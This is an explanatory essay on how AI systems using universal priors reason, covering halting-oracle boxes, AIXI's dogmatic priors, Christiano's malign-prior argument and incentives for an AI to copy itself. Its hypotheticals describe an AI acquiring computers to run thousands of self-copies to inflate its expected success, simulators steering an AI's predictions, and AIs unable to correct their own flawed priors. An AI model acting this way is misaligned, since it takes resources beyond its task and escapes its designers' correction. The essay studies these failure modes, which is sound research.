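Suppose designers give an AI the universal distribution, which weights each possible world by the length of the programs that generate it. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who offer to sell Earth black boxes that solve the halting problem. Each box can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do for every program. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no fault, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It considers only worlds that a program can generate,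 so it gives a genuine box a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has been right every time by chance.

Bayes's rule can't raise a prior of zero, because it multiplies the prior by a number, and zero times anything is zero. But if a guesser would get each test right half the time, 100 correct answers would raise a sceptic's credence from 1 in 10³⁰ to about 56%, and 150 would make the sceptic practically certain.

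Finney asked how well anyone could test such a box. The aliens might have found a fast way to solve a large class of problems whose answers are easy to check but seem hard to find. An ordinary computer that used this method could probably pass many of the scientists' tests. And if the box's answer is that a program never stops, nobody can confirm it by running the program. The AI's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but some possible evidence should be able to weaken it.

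Dai considered basing the distribution on a more powerful kind of computer, but it would then give zero probability to devices more powerful still. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives a more general argument. For any distribution P, there is a smallest whole number to which P gives less than some extremely tiny probability. That is a short description of the number, so a distribution that favours things with short descriptions should give the number a reasonable probability, but by definition P doesn't. One reader thought the number might just deserve a tiny probability. The reply was that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that finds the number and shows it to us.

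The strongest defence of the universal distribution is that an AI can use the box without believing in it. When Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, raised the problem again, Yudkowsky answered that the distribution doesn't have to assume a computable universe. It is a mixture of every computable way of making predictions, including the predictions of a person who has decided to trust the box. If that person's method has a weight of (1/2)^k in the mixture and gives a series of observations a probability of q, the mixture gives the same series a probability of at least

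(1/2)^k × q

If we score forecasters by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture can never fall more than k points behind. With k = 1,000, the most it can ever fall behind is what it would lose by treating 1,000 certainties as coin tosses. *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* points out that this holds even if no program could generate the observations. So after enough tests, the AI in Dai's story should expect the box to pass the next one. It would attribute the success to some very long program, but it could still use the answers.

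Dai agreed, but only if forecasters have to write their probabilities as ordinary numerals. In one of his examples, the next digit has a 1/BB(100) probability of being 0, and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). BB(n) is a "busy beaver" number, roughly the longest that a program of size n can run before it stops. It grows faster than any function a program can compute. A person can see that the prize more than makes up for the odds without working out either number, but an AI limited to numerals can't. Dai concluded that the universal distribution isn't guaranteed to be best for either forming beliefs or making decisions. This limitation matters only in worlds with uncomputable processes, and nobody has found such a process in ours.

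The defence is strongest for a Bayesian reasoner that cares about what it will observe. It is weaker for a measure-based reasoner, which uses its weights to decide how much each world counts. If uncomputable worlds have a weight of zero, the AI will never sacrifice anything for the people in them, however well it predicts. Dai noted that anyone who isn't certain such worlds are impossible needs a measure that gives those worlds some weight, even if measure is only a degree of concern.

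Even a prior that contains no zeros can be impossible to correct. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives an example for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For any policy that a program can follow, however bad, there is a possible world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. A "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on that world. An agent that follows the policy sees the same things it would see in a normal world, so its credence in this punishment never changes.

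Suppose the threatening world has a weight of 99% and the normal one 1%, and total reward runs from 0 to 1. If obeying earns 0.1 and the best alternative would earn 1 in the normal world, disobeying has an expected value of 0.01, so the agent obeys. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the agent keeps to the policy only while its expected reward stays far enough above zero, which here means at least 0.01. The dogmatic prior is a risk for both of Dai's agents, because no observation they are willing to make distinguishes the two worlds. Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but it is a universal prior, so requiring that the prior allow for every computable world isn't enough to exclude it.

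In 2010 Dai extended his worry from the prior to Bayesian updating itself. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* argues that an AI that maximises expected utility with the universal distribution could never realise that its prior was wrong, or that updating is sometimes a mistake. People, by contrast, began without a concept of probability, invented Bayesian updating and later came to doubt it. Dai didn't know why evolution had given us the ability to do this. Almost all minds might have it, with utility maximisers a rare exception. It might also be a side effect of other abilities, or luck.

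An AI that updates its probabilities on evidence may rewrite itself to stop updating. It would do so only because the change looks best given its current credences, so any errors in those credences would become part of the new policy. If updating is correct, a measure-based AI can't discover this by comparing policies under its original prior, because its own policy always comes out best by that standard. Designers who are unsure which method is right therefore can't expect either kind of AI to correct their choice, and would need to let people change the method later.

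### Predictions swayed by simulators

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal distribution might be "malign", because some of the worlds it includes contain beings who want to influence whoever uses it. Put generally, the argument has five premises:

1. The universal distribution favours short programs and ignores how long they take to run.
2. Some short programs generate whole universes in which intelligent life evolves.
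3. Some of these beings want to affect other universes, and can work out who there uses the universal distribution to make important decisions.
4. They can reproduce everything that such a decision maker has observed so far, and then choose what the simulated decision maker observes next.
5. Together, these simulations have at least as much weight as the original.

If all five are true, an AI that uses the distribution will make predictions that depend on what the simulators want it to do.

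*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later version of the argument, supports the second premise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules can produce very complex behaviour. Dai defended the fifth premise with a comparison quoted in Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. A program that locates a real planet must specify the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and the planet's position. A program that locates a simulation of that planet in another universe with the same laws must specify those laws, a different initial state and the simulation's position. The two programs could be about equally long, which would give the planet and the simulation about equal weight. If the simulators run a trillion simulations, together these would have about a trillion times the planet's weight.

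The argument also works without the universal distribution. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi imagined that humanity asks an honest AI whether, in ten years, its president will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having accepted their demands. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the AI reasons that it is probably in one of many simulations that contain only itself and take little compute to run. It also thinks that most simulators have values closer to the aliens', so they will show it a satisfied president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

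A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an AI. The AI agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it doubts that he does. Both could be reasoning correctly from their own evidence, and people who rely on the AI's credences would still suffer as a result.

Matolcsi thought the main mistake was to ask the AI for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real decision. The right choice is worth a trillion units in the real world, and pleasing the simulators is worth one unit in each simulation. An AI that reports only what it is likely to observe will be almost certain it is in a simulation and will give the answer that pleases the simulators. A measure-based reasoner compares a trillion units with a million and makes the right choice. So does a Bayesian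 reasoner that cares about everyone and takes only its share of the credit. The danger is greatest for a Bayesian reasoner that cares only about its own future observations, or that has no goal except accurate prediction.

Simulators can still influence a measure-based reasoner if its prior gives their universe a lot of weight, as in Demski's example of powerful beings who offer the AI a trade. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether the AI's designers wanted it to have those weights.

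The third premise seems especially doubtful. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that no program can calculate the universal distribution, so beings in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could look for people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that has to generate a whole universe first is extremely slow. If the approximation did include the simulators' own universe, they would be simulating someone who was simulating them, and might never reach the moment they wanted to influence. A commenter replied that they wouldn't need a complete simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without reproducing the whole government.

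In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano described a civilisation that spends a tiny fraction of its resources on this for billions of years and never learns whether it worked. A program that generates the civilisation's universe also needs a rule for reading an output from it, and the inhabitants would try to put their message where that rule might read it. A critic objected that the inhabitants have no information about the rule, so intelligence wouldn't help them guess it. Christiano answered that they could write the message in many places, some very conspicuous, while the real observations might come from one ordinary camera on one planet.

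Wyeth already knew that the universal distribution doesn't account for being run on a computer inside the world it predicts, but conversations with other researchers persuaded him that this gives the argument some support. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) had identified this gap as an open problem. Solomonoff's theory separates the agent from its environment, and nobody had a version for an agent that is part of the world. Under such a prior, it is a surprising coincidence that the data come from somewhere as special as the sensors of a computer on an inhabited planet. A universe full of beings who simulate decision makers would explain this coincidence, so that hypothesis is assigned more probability than it should be.

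Even so, Wyeth guessed that the distribution probably isn't malign "in practice". The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and contain enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a lot about other universes. Each important decision that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis, although Dai pointed out that simulators could keep starting new simulations from later moments. Matolcsi expected the argument to make no practical difference in the near future. That seems right, but designers can still remove much of the risk by not letting an AI's probabilities alone determine an important decision.

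### Incentives to make copies

An AI doesn't need outside simulators to distort its expectations, because it can do this by copying itself. Yudkowsky discussed the problem in a 2009 post on what he called the "anthropic trilemma". Suppose an AI wants its own future experiences to be good, and expects to become each of its successors with equal probability. It starts a project with a 1% chance of success. If the project fails, the AI continues as one program, and if it succeeds, the AI runs 9,900 copies of itself. Its chance of experiencing success is then

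(0.01 × 9,900) / (0.01 × 9,900 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.99

The project still fails 99% of the time for everyone else.

Copying itself could change which project the AI chooses. Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of producing a value of 1, and a risky one has a 1% chance of producing a value of 2. Without copying, their expected values are 0.9 and 0.02. If the AI makes 9,900 copies of itself after either project succeeds, the expected values rise to almost exactly 1 and about 1.98, so it chooses the risky project. It also has a reason to acquire the computers it needs to run the copies.

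The plan leads to strange predictions that should make the AI doubt its reasoning. If the AI shuts down all but one of the copies after an hour, it again has one successor whether the project succeeds or fails. Before it starts, it is therefore 99% sure that it will experience success during that hour and 99% sure that it will remember failure the next day, even though shutting down the extra copies doesn't turn any success into a failure.

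The incentive is a risk for a Bayesian reasoner with selfish goals, especially one that accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA). In a small world, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) offers some protection, because it gives success its 1% chance first and then divides that chance among the copies. But in a multiverse the project succeeds in 1% of places, and those places contain 99% of the AI's successors, so SSA, like SIA, gives a 99% chance of success. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the AI a goal outside itself. If the AI wants to cure a disease, for example, having 9,900 copies see the cure is no better than having one.

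An altruistic AI can have a different reason to make copies. Suppose it has a million units of computing power. It can use 100 units to create a new person with a varied life worth 10, or one unit to re-run a short, pleasant life worth 1. If every copy counts in full, the options are:

Varied lives: 10,000 × 10 = 100,000

Repeated lives: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000

The AI could fill its computers with a million copies of a single pleasant life. If the value of repetition grows only with the square root of the number of copies, those lives are worth only as much as 1,000 single lives, and a million varied lives would be far better. Any altruist that adds up the value of copies has this problem, whether or not it updates its probabilities. Correcting the AI's probabilities won't solve it because the disagreement is about values.

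An AI that gives people more weight when a shorter program can locate them has an incentive to make them easier to find, so it might build landmarks instead of hospitals. Matolcsi's 2024 post mentions a friend who accepts such weights and thought that our souls must have gained a lot when people made an object hotter than any other known in the universe. A program might locate us more easily by searching for that object. If this saved 20 bits, everyone nearby would count about a million times as much, although their lives would be no better.

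Copying could also distort the AI's efforts to learn what people want. Ann gives world A a weight of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, and the A project is better only if the average is above 5/6. If Ann's mind were software and she made eleven copies of herself, the average would rise from 0.5 to about 0.84, and the AI would switch to her preferred project. An AI that lets copies vote needs a rule to stop people from gaining influence this way, and the rule has to define when a copy has become a different person.

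### Double counting by accident

A system that combines parts of Dai's two agents might count evidence twice, though neither agent does so on its own. Suppose one team builds a module that reads printouts and reports updated probabilities, and another builds a planner that adds up the results for every running instance of the AI, because instances in the same situation will act alike. Each module could work well in a suitable system. Combined, they would count the printout twice and accept a possible loss of up to 9,801 in the printout bet, when the right limit is 99.

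The system can also make the opposite mistake. If the first module reports fixed credences and the planner considers only one instance, the system ignores the printout and rejects any bet where the possible loss exceeds the gain.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the double counting. When only one instance runs, the planner's total has one term, so the system behaves like a normal Bayesian reasoner. The error appears when the operator runs many instances and more of them see a 0 if X is 0 than if X is 1. To catch it, a test has to include many instances, or at least tell the planner that they exist.

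The test should also vary how reliable the printouts are. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the highest acceptable loss should fall from 99 to 9. In a system that double counts, it falls from 9,801 to 81. An AI that values outcomes by the square of the number of people helped could produce the same figures as the double-counting system, so the tester needs another question to tell bad probabilities from unusual values. With one instance running and no evidence to interpret, the AI could choose between helping 20 people for certain and a 50% chance of helping 30. An AI that values people proportionally prefers the first option, by 20 to 15, while one that squares the numbers prefers the second, by 450 to 400.

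The fault is easy to fix, because the designers only have to change one of the two modules, but it is hard to notice. Engineers would call both initial and updated credences "probabilities", and the name doesn't show which kind the planner is receiving.

### Language models

Current language models are trained to predict text and then rewarded for useful answers, without an explicit prior over possible worlds. So the arguments about uncomputable worlds and simulators, which concern agents that use a formal prior, don't apply to them directly. A model could keep a bad behavior that its training never tested, somewhat as AIXI keeps to its dogmatic policy, but its developers can retrain it.

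Copies are a more immediate issue, because operators run many instances of one model at once. These usually aren't exact copies in Dai's sense, because they receive different inputs. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so two instances with the same input can give different answers, although the probability of each answer is the same for both.

Suppose 1,000 instances each decide whether to use a shared service. Each use gains 1 unit, but if more than 500 instances use the service, it fails, which loses 2,000 units in total. An instance that considers only its own effect will almost always expect to gain, since one more user very rarely causes the failure. If every instance uses the service with a probability of 60%, about 600 will use it, for a net loss of about 1,400 units. With a probability of 40%, about 400 will use it, for a gain of about 400. An instance that takes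 total responsibility should therefore compare these probabilities instead of asking whether all the instances will use the service. Training usually scores one response at a time, so it does little to teach a model to make this comparison.

Researchers have begun to ask language models about Newcomb-like problems, where someone has predicted the agent's choice. There is little evidence on how models handle Sleeping Beauty or duplication, and none that would settle which of Dai's agents they resemble. A model's answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence because its training data probably includes many people's answers. The model might also defend one view in an essay and act on another during a task.

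The printout case would make a better experiment if researchers changed the story so that a model couldn't recognise it. They could tell each of 100 instances that exactly one printout is wrong, then ask for its credence that X is 0 and the largest loss it would risk to gain 1. A Bayesian reasoner would answer 0.99 and 99, and a measure-based reasoner 0.5 and 99. A model that counted the evidence twice would answer 0.99 and 9,801. Researchers would need to repeat the test with real tasks and different numbers of instances before treating the answers as a sign of how the model makes decisions.
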